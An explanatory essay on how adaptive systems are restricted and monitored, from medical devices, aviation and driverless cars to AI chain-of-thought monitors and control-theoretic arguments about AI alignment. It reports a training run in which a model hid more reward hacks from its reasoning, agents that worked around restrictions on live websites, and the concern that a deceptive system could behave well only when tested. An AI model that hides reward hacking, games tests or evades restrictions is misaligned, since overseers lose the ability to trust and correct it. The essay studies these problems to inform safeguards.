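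### A penalty on written reasoning

Another way to supervise an agent is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. *SEABench* reports that a monitor built for Kimi K2.5 blocked 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by rewritten instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by rewritten tools, where the reasoning may look harmless while the fault is in the tool's code. Such a monitor works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the agent is going to do.

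*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not produce a released model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

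This resembles the waterbed effect, since hacks disappear from view in one place and appear in another. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, which suggests that the penalty increased the total number of hacks as well as moving them. The figures below assume that these signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks and that the model made 100 hacks at the start.

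| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks rose by 35 while the others fell by only 9, so the total was not conserved. The 61% drop must refer to how often the terms appeared, not to the number of hacks the model admitted. If admitted hacks had fallen by 61%, a silent share of 36.4% would mean the total had dropped by almost half.

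In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open, but weaker evidence about why hacking increased. It may have increased simply because the shortcuts earned rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and such a method might separate the two effects.

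Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows this policy can still penalise the shortcuts in the model's actions, so discouraging them did not require the loss of openness. But avoiding the penalty may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

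## Deployed systems: how engineers and regulators restrict adaptation

Makers of medical devices, aircraft and driverless cars have more to lose from a failure than researchers experimenting with self-evolving agents, so most of them let a system learn only before release. Some regulators allow more change by approving a range of updates in advance. Some engineers instead put a proved safeguard around a part that nobody has proved safe, so that the part can change freely.

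### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A program that reads medical scans can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. Retraining might restore its accuracy, but in the United States a change that could significantly affect a device's safety normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for later changes at the same time as the original device.

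The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three documents:

- a description of every planned change, including how often it will happen, whether software will make it automatically, and whether all copies of the device will change or only those at a particular hospital
- a protocol that fixes the data, the retraining method, the tests and the scores a new version must reach
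- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The FDA's August 2025 version keeps these three parts.

Under such a plan, a maker might retrain the program on new data from the same kind of patients, accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the program to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The device's intended use must stay the same. The FDA wants the list of changes to be short and specific enough to test. A maker that departs from the plan can generally no longer sell the device legally, and changing the plan generally requires a new review.

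The plan resembles the provably safe radius for self-modifying systems, since both define which changes are allowed before anyone proposes a particular one. But the FDA relies on tests rather than a proof, and each new version has to pass them.

One example is Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the new version had to do no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

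Keeping the original targets prevents a slow decline. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the version before it, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without any version failing a test.

Each test also needs patients. Suppose a program detects 90% of cases in its test. To rule out a true sensitivity below 85% with 95% confidence, the maker needs about 100 patients with the disease. To rule out a sensitivity below 89%, it needs about 2,400. A maker that updates every week and wants fresh patients for every test would soon run out of them, particularly if the disease is rare. The need for patients therefore limits frequent adaptation, but it would hardly affect a maker that updates once a year.

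Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and think makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. The figure doesn't show that the FDA rejected plans. Some makers may never have wanted to update their devices, and for the first two of the three years the FDA had not issued its final guidance.

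The FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that retrain themselves automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit these updates. In practice, according to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock the learned part of a device once it is authorised.

In Europe, too, an update can trigger a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* attributes the many static models on the European market largely to the cost and paperwork of these assessments. The European Union's AI Act exempts changes that the maker defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. Such exemptions also can't cover improvements that nobody anticipated, which may be the most valuable kind a learning system could find.

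### Frozen models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter about learning in operation. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024, covers only models that learn offline and stay frozen once approved. Models that keep learning in flight therefore have no accepted route to approval under this guidance. An airline could still get a better model, but only as a new version that has itself been approved.

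EASA began turning its guidance into rules in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) describes a general framework for systems that assist people or work alongside them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third issue of the concept paper and a wider technical scope among the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027.

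Aviation's standard of proof helps explain the caution. A failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore have to analyse the design as well as test it, and an analysis of one decision rule doesn't automatically apply to its replacement.

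### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Run-time assurance does not require engineers to analyse the learned part of a system. In one version, the Simplex architecture, an unverified primary controller normally runs the plant. A simple monitor checks each command before it takes effect and switches to a backup controller if the command would lead to an unsafe state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* using the example of a car heading for a wall.

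Suppose the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. From a speed v, it needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second (45 mph). Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the command that the primary controller wants to give.
2. It calculates where the car would be a tenth of a second later.
3. It checks whether full braking from there would stop the car before the wall.
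4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, it brakes.

Say the car is 28 metres from the wall and the primary controller commands it to hold its speed. That would take the car to 26 metres, where it could still stop in time, so the monitor allows it. A tenth of a second later, the primary controller gives the same command, which would take the car to 24 metres, too close to stop in time. The monitor brakes instead, and the car stops one metre from the wall.

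The proof starts from a state in which full braking would keep the car safe. The monitor allows a command only after checking that full braking would still keep the car safe afterwards, and otherwise it brakes at once. The car can therefore always stop safely.

The guarantee is the same whether the primary controller is a person, a neural network or an agent that rewrites itself every second, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the controller. Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance lets designers "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". Making the primary controller more adaptive doesn't weaken the guarantee here, as it would if adaptivity and guaranteed safety had a fixed total.

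### What the safeguard costs

How much the guarantee restricts the system depends mainly on how well the designer knows the plant. If the road may be wet and the designer can count on braking at only 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance to assume at 20 metres per second rises from 25 to 40 metres. The monitor must then keep the car out of another 15 metres of road at that speed, even on dry days when the extra distance is unnecessary.

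A monitor that estimated the road's grip as the car drove could recover most of this space. Its guarantee would then depend on the estimate, and if the car ran onto ice, the monitor might detect the change too late to stop it. The proof therefore needs an extra assumption if the monitor adapts, but not if only the primary controller does.

In the example of the car and the wall, a single formula separates the safe states from the unsafe ones. For a plant with many variables, engineers often can't calculate the whole safe region and have to use a small part of it, which restricts the primary controller more than the physics requires. They can instead simulate the backup plan during operation, as the car's monitor does, but long simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs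 significantly from the model.

The backup planner can be complex and unproved, as long as the monitor checks each plan it proposes. If the planner fails to find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. A neural network can therefore generate the backup plans as well as handle normal driving.

Switching suddenly between two controllers can be rough on passengers and machinery. A gentler filter changes the requested command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. In a simulation by Hobbs and colleagues, this filter intervened more gradually than the switch but was slightly more conservative.

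A filter's guarantee covers only the dangers that its designer specified. If an aircraft has separate monitors for the ground and for a forbidden zone, a maneuver to avoid the ground could take it into the zone. A filter might also keep a system safe but stop it from doing its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most filters for driverless vehicles focus on collisions, road boundaries and similar local dangers, not on whether the vehicle can still finish its trip. A car that stops in front of every obstacle and never finds a way around would satisfy the proof above.

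### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The best-known example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. The primary controller is a human pilot, so the system's record isn't direct evidence about learned policies. But a pilot is also an adaptive controller whose behaviour nobody can prove safe, and the monitor doesn't need a model of that behaviour.

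Auto GCAS stores a digital map of the terrain and continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. Unlike the X-15's adaptive controller, which had to approach the edge of stability to find it, Auto GCAS calculates its limit from a map and a model.

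Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help if the pilot is unconscious. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had put six such systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate. Many warnings came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

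The designers of Auto GCAS therefore measured how late a recovery had to begin to avoid annoying pilots. They had pilots dive towards the ground at many angles and pull up when they felt they had to, which was usually about 1.5 seconds before it would have been too late. Burns says the system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, an aircraft loses nearly 480 feet of height per second, so a recovery begun that late clears the ground by roughly 120 to 380 feet. Acting at 1.5 seconds would leave about 700 feet, but it would interrupt pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

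The requirements put this concern ahead of preventing collisions. In order of priority, the system must do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions. It must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or if the aircraft is too slow or a part the system relies on has failed. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. They can also turn the system off, which one pilot told researchers they would probably do after a single false recovery.

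Each of these exceptions removes some cases from the guarantee. In theory, the monitor protects the aircraft whatever the primary controller does, but here the primary controller is the pilot, who can turn the monitor off. The designers accepted a weaker guarantee so that pilots would leave the monitor on. A learned controller wouldn't get annoyed by interruptions, so its designers could deny it access to the switch, but the people operating it might still turn off a safeguard that kept interrupting their work.

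Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had caused three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

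### Driverless cars that learn between releases

Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

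Waymo changes its driving software between releases, not while its cars are driving. In December 2023, for example, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to the company's account of the recall that followed, engineers wrote and tested a fix, began installing it nine days after the collisions, and finished in January.

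If the fleet had learned on the road, the second car might have avoided its collision, but the fleet might also have learned the wrong response from one unusual collision and spread it to every car within minutes. Waiting for a software release gives engineers time to test a change, but it leaves a known fault in place until they finish. At the end of November 2026, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

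In the meantime, a company or regulator can restrict where the cars drive, as both did with freeways. This leaves the policy unchanged but limits the situations in which people have to trust it. The freeway restriction also removes service for all freeway trips, including the great majority that would never have encountered a closure.

The 82% figure and the suspension are compatible, because an average over hundreds of millions of miles can be excellent while the cars handle a rare situation badly. Since all the cars run similar software, several may make the same mistake. The record also combines many software releases, and the latest one has driven only some of those miles. Even the total mileage is small for judging the rarest and worst outcomes. Driving 270 million miles without a fatal crash would rule out only rates above about one in 90 million miles, which is close to the American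 average for human drivers.

### Agents that worked around a restriction

Language-model agents are harder to confine than cars. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, an agent worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

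An agent with frozen weights can find a way around an obstacle within a single task, so a ban on learning after release would not prevent this kind of failure. A restriction helps only if the agent cannot get around it. The monitor in run-time assurance meets this condition because every command to the brakes or the control surfaces passes through it.

Cutting off the internet is a crude version of the same idea. Nobody has to decide which actions on which websites are harmful, and it works however capable the agent is, as long as the connection really is closed. But developers then can't use the evaluations to see how the agent behaves on live websites, which is one of the things they most want to know before releasing it.

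A more selective monitor would need to predict what each action will do on someone else's server. It would also need a safe backup, such as stopping the agent. Because stopping doesn't withdraw a form that the agent has already sent, the monitor would have to recognise a harmful action before the agent takes it. The F-16's designers had a good model of the aircraft, a map of the ground and one manoeuvre that nearly always works, but nobody has an equivalent for the web.

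### Missing comparisons

To measure what is lost by restricting a system's adaptation, one would compare it with a less restricted version doing the same work. Field records almost never contain such a comparison. Waymo's analysis compares its cars with human drivers, not with Waymo cars that learn on the road. EASA's guidance excludes aircraft systems that learn in flight, so approvals under it can't produce a record of how those systems perform. Neither the lack of accidents with such systems nor their absence from service is therefore evidence of how safe they are.

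*AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss isn't a reportable event. A harmful update might show up there as a cluster of failures, while a locked program that slowly gets worse might never appear. Comparing updating with locking by reported harm would therefore tend to underestimate the harm from locking.

Of these systems, Auto GCAS offers the clearest evidence of what would have happened without it. When it acts with half a second left and the pilot is unconscious, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed otherwise. The count of saves is therefore unusually convincing, but it measures the benefit of a safeguard, not how much safety is lost by letting a controller adapt.

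Comparing a locked program with a retrained one is easiest when the software only gives advice. A hospital can run both on the same scans and see which is right more often, much as Fibresolve's makers tested their new version against the old one. This works less well for a car or an agent, because its actions change what it encounters next. Engineers can record what a new driving policy would have done, but once its choice differs from what the policy in control did, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

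## The argument from control theory to limits on alignment

Since field records can't settle the matter, some writers argue by analogy. Feedback control has limits that no design can remove, they reason, so alignment must have them too. One forum commenter called the trade-off between performance and robustness "an iron law". Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that keeps learning stays safe only if something keeps detecting and correcting its harmful effects.
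2. Whatever does this is a feedback controller.
3. Feedback controllers have limits that no design can remove.
4. For an advanced AI, these limits leave less control than safety requires.
5. Therefore nobody can guarantee that such an AI will stay safe.

The first premise has exceptions. A robot arm that can't reach past its cage is no danger to people outside, even if nobody monitors it. But nobody can foresee everything an AI might do on the open internet, so the premise is reasonable for such a system. The second premise is close to a definition, and earlier sections support the third for most real plants. The fourth is the hard one to establish, because Bode's integral also applies to ordinary cruise control, which still holds a car's speed.

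### Tracking every effect

Remmelt Ellen has tried to establish the fourth premise, drawing on Forrest Landry's work. *Limits to Control*, on the EA Forum, describes the research field this work belongs to. It discusses an AI that is a collection of artificial parts, keeps learning, and maintains itself without people. It defines such an AI as safe if the conditions the AI causes stay within the range people need to survive, in practice for hundreds of years.

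Ellen argues that monitoring the effects of one piece of code requires many other pieces, which have effects of their own, so the monitoring can never be complete. Correction also takes time, during which a small error can grow into a large one. Finally, parts whose side effects help them get repaired and copied will become more common. Computer hardware needs no oxygen and tolerates temperatures that would kill people, so over time these side effects would make the planet suit machines rather than people.

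Most controllers don't need complete monitoring. A thermostat doesn't track individual air molecules, and the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system doesn't model the pilot's thoughts. A controller has to track only effects that could become dangerous before it can act. If correction takes ten seconds, an error that doubles every second grows about a thousandfold in that time, but the controller can ignore an error that halves every second. Ellen would need to show that some harmful effects of an AI both grow quickly and stay hidden. The possibility of such effects is enough to rule out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't support Ellen's stronger conclusion that the AI would necessarily cause human extinction.

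A critic replied to Ellen that an aligned AI would notice the pull towards machine-friendly conditions and build successors with enough error correction to resist it. Ellen answered that correcting errors at one level, such as flipped bits, doesn't catch errors at higher levels, such as a wrong goal.

Engineering experience supports Ellen here. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the standard calculation for redundant parts. If two parts each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. This protection failed on the first Ariane 5 rocket, as Alderson and Doyle (2010) describe in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*. A software fault crashed the main flight computer, and the rocket switched to a backup that had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. Extra copies protect against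 random faults but not against a mistake that all the copies share. However, a different kind of check might have caught the mistake, so the accident doesn't show that errors at higher levels can't be corrected.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who think such an AI can be controlled. He wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle, and that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in it. The lack of a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable, but it is a good reason to study the question. Ellen suggests that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars looking for a solution should spend a few million finding out whether one exists.

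### The law of requisite variety

Supporters of the argument also cite a law that the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Suppose a regulator has three possible responses to nine possible disturbances, and that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. A given outcome can then result from at most three disturbances, one for each response. The nine disturbances must therefore lead to at least three outcomes, however cleverly the regulator chooses. In general, with D disturbances and R responses,

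number of outcomes ≥ D/R.

A regulator can hold a system to a single outcome only if it has at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, related this law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. The law also resembles Martins and Dahleh's limit on how much a controller can suppress disturbances with a given number of bits of measurement per step.

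When the law is applied to AI, people are the regulator and the AI is the source of disturbances. The law seems to imply that people can't control an AI that has far more possible actions than they have responses, but it assumes that no single response can make different disturbances turn out the same. A roof, for example, keeps a house dry in any pattern of rain. Similarly, disconnecting an AI from the internet would stop it from attacking any website, provided the AI can't prevent or get around the disconnection. Counting actions doesn't show whether people can keep such a response available.

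Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as a general truth could make designers overlook effective controllers. Where the law's assumption holds, regulators with more responses have an advantage, which is a reason to make safeguards more capable and perhaps more adaptive.

An essay also titled *Requisite Variety* applies the idea to telling an AI what people want. The amount of information this takes is unknown and depends partly on how the AI represents the world. If the AI's concepts resemble ours, a short description might be enough. Otherwise, the description could need about as much information as a simulation of a human brain, and the AI might have to consult people before every major decision.

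### Robust yet fragile

Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, offer a more careful version of the analogy, comparing engineering with living things. They observe that a Boeing 777 has about 150,000 different subsystem modules and roughly 1,000 computers, and that most of this complexity is there to make the aircraft robust. In a wind tunnel, a copy without nearly all of these modules would have about the same lift, mass and cruising speed, but it would lack the control systems needed for real flight.

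These control systems bring new ways to fail. A toy robot without a controller rolls along, but a small bug in a robot built to avoid collisions could make it steer into obstacles. The immune system protects the body from parasites but can also attack the body. Csete and Doyle call the general pattern "conservation of fragility", defining fragility as the logarithm of the sensitivity function. In their example, Bode's integral makes the total fragility across all frequencies zero.

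They write that this holds for any control system, although they concede in a note that the equation becomes an inequality in rare cases. The result also depends on the loop's high-frequency behaviour, as the first-order car showed. The immune system has no known integral of this kind, so conservation is a metaphor when applied to the body as a whole.

*Complexity and robustness* (2002) argues that highly optimised systems are inevitably robust in some ways and fragile in others. To see one way this can happen, suppose a designer divides one unit of protection between two kinds of shock, one common and one rare. The common shock has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and the rare one has a 0.1% chance. The damage from a shock is 1 divided by the protection against it.

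| | Equal protection | Protection chosen to minimise average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the common shock | 2 | 1.1 |
| Damage from the rare shock | 2 | 11 |
| Average damage per year | 0.202 | 0.121 |

The optimised design does better on average than the equal design but suffers ten times as much damage from the rare shock as from the common one. If the rare shock became as frequent as the common one, the optimised design would suffer three times the average damage of the equal design. A second unit of protection would halve every figure in the table, so no total is conserved. The fragility comes from a limited budget and an estimate of the risks that may be wrong.

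Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern, since it almost never misbehaved in tests close to its training but misbehaved much more often in situations far from it. The practical advice for developers is to find out where fragility has moved. Csete and Doyle recommend putting it where uncertainty is small. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control*, a study of how tissues regulate their growth, similarly describes control as moving fragility to quantities that are more reliable or easier to control.

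### Finding the plant and the integral

A few good examples can be enough to extend a warning like this from one field to another, but a theorem applies only if the new case meets its assumptions. To check that, we have to identify what corresponds to the plant, the frequencies and the integral. A language model can be part of at least three kinds of loop.

| Loop | Plant | Controller | Obstacle to applying Bode's integral |
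|---|---|---|---|
| An agent at work | Files, websites or machines | The model and its software | Most such plants are not linear |
| Training | The model's weights | The developer's updates | Behaviour depends on the weights in complicated ways |
| Oversight | The AI | People and monitors | The AI may change its behaviour in response to the monitoring |

In the first loop, the theorem sometimes applies in full. If a language model flew the X-29, it would be subject to the same minimum amplification as any other controller, because the limit comes from the aircraft and its hardware. This restricts how steadily the model could fly, but it doesn't determine whether the model would try to do what people want.

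Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, supplies a simple model of the training loop. With one weight w and a safety score y whose target is zero, a version of it is

y(t) = w(t) + d(t), w(t+1) = w(t) − K y(t).

Here d is a disturbance to the score, such as a change in what users ask, and K is the share of the measured error that each update corrects. With K = 1, the next score is d(t+1) − d(t). One update then cancels a constant disturbance, but the effect of a disturbance that alternates between +1 and −1 doubles, because each correction arrives just as the disturbance reverses.

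| Share of the error corrected | Effect on a disturbance that repeats every 100 updates | Effect on a disturbance that reverses at every update |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 0.54 | × 1.05 |
| 50% | × 0.13 | × 1.33 |
| 100% | × 0.06 | × 2.00 |

The average of ln|S| over all frequencies is zero in every row. Each part of Bode's theorem therefore has a counterpart in this model: the plant is the weight, frequency is how often the disturbance reverses, and the conserved integral is the average logarithm of the amplification. The last column could be familiar to a developer who corrects a model after every wave of complaints.

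The conserved quantity describes how disturbances of different speeds affect a single score. It is neither safety nor the sum of safety and adaptivity, and it doesn't limit how much the model can learn. The amplification hardly matters if users' behaviour seldom reverses from one update to the next.

Safety as a whole also has no obvious scale. Alderson and Doyle define a system as robust when a given property of it stays the same under a given set of changes. They argue that calling a whole system robust or fragile, without naming the property and the changes, can only mean that its designers handled the trade-offs well or badly. Bode's integral can add its contributions because they all measure the amplification of the same signal. Nobody has found a common unit for refusing to help build a weapon, keeping medical records private and accepting shutdown.

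The known limits also can't be combined into a single law. Alderson and Doyle point out that the classic limits on communication, control and computation rest on largely unrelated assumptions, which makes them a poor foundation for an integrated theory of robustness, though they see some progress towards connecting these limits. Each impossibility theorem may therefore fail to apply for its own reason, so a long list of them isn't cumulative evidence against alignment.

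Biologists have begun to check the analogy case by case. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* notes that researchers still know little about how biological feedback differs from engineered feedback, so it measures how robust biological feedback is when its biochemistry varies. Applying Bode's law to training would require similar work on real models.

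### Using control theory to align AI

Some researchers treat control theory as a source of methods for alignment rather than limits on it. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) considers agents that keep learning and, eventually, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. It argues that aligning such agents once, with a fixed training method, won't be enough, and that they will need continual feedback to keep them stable.

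Perrier wants formal control theory to be central to alignment research. *Out of Control* divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to public policy. Perrier asks researchers to state which layer each safeguard measures and acts on, which would help them see when two safeguards interfere. Perrier accepts that large models are too complicated for exact analysis but argues that approximate models can still give useful bounds.

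The paper's worked example treats all the weights as one long list, estimates them from a single safety score and computes the updates with the lowest expected cost. But a single score may not provide enough information to estimate the weights. If the score depends only on the sum of two weights, one could rise by 5 and the other fall by 5 without changing the score. If training noise moves the weights independently, the uncertainty about their difference grows without limit, and the steady estimator that Perrier's solution requires does not exist. Åström pointed out the same kind of hidden drift in the Rohrs example.

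A developer can read the weights directly, which removes this difficulty, but then has the harder problem of working out which combinations of weights matter for safety. The method is also LQG, which Doyle showed has no guaranteed margins. Perrier lists robust control among the tools that could help, but the example doesn't use it.

### Guarantees from a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue for quantitative guarantees based on a world model, because testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

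The argument includes a comparison between AI and bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows that theory can greatly improve safety, but bridges, unlike some AI systems, don't learn or exploit loopholes in their specifications.

For AI, the world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should over-approximate if possible, allowing for everything the real world might do and perhaps more. When a formal proof isn't feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues would even accept an estimated bound on the probability of harm, if the estimate converges as computation increases.

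Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show the world model is accurate enough. He would rather work directly on identifying threats. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known about practical obstacles to verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

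A commenter on Dickson's essay answered the objection from undecidability much as Melo and colleagues did, by pointing out that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. The commenter added that physicists have a complete formal theory of the physical laws of everyday life. But that theory doesn't provide a usable model of a person, and many of the feared harms involve an AI persuading or deceiving people. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

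The problem is similar to that of the car whose monitor had to assume a wet road. A verifier that assumed any text might lead any reader to do anything could not approve any text. A narrower model of readers would let the AI say more but might be wrong about some of them. For a given state of knowledge, a stronger guarantee therefore makes the AI less useful, though better psychology would improve both the guarantee and the AI's usefulness. This tradeoff does not depend on how adaptive the AI is, because readers are just as hard to predict even if the AI's weights never change. The approach is more promising where the world model is mostly physics, as in a power station or a chemical plant.

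### Patching and optimising

In the lecture post *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) doubts that either AI or control theory has a satisfactory approach. AI researchers tend to build first, patch bugs later and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable, whereas control theorists want the mathematics before anyone builds anything. Recht argues that both fields draw on optimal control, which chooses actions to minimise a cost function, and that both trust it too much.

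We cannot find exact solutions to optimal control problems with many steps, although some AI enthusiasts treat optimal control as a universal recipe for decisions. Uncertain measurements make these problems harder still, and in some cases undecidable. A supposedly superintelligent optimiser would therefore be doing something other than solving the stated problem, and Recht says we could only guess what. This is also a difficulty for arguments that predict an AI's behaviour by assuming it optimises perfectly.

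Control theorists make the more modest claim that optimisation helps organise a design and often makes it robust. Recht cites Doyle's example as a reason not to rely on that robustness. He adds that a designer who minimises only cost gets "cheap, fragile garbage".

Recht concludes that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes, not from mathematical rigour. In a later post, *Reticulating Splines* (2026), he describes the hope in robotics that enough simulation will remove the need for real-world troubleshooting. If his earlier conclusion is right, simulation can't fully replace pilot programmes.

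The history of adaptive control supports much of this, since trials exposed failures that the stability proofs did not cover. But engineers who rely on expertise without theory can also waste effort, as they did in the search for a better X-29 controller.
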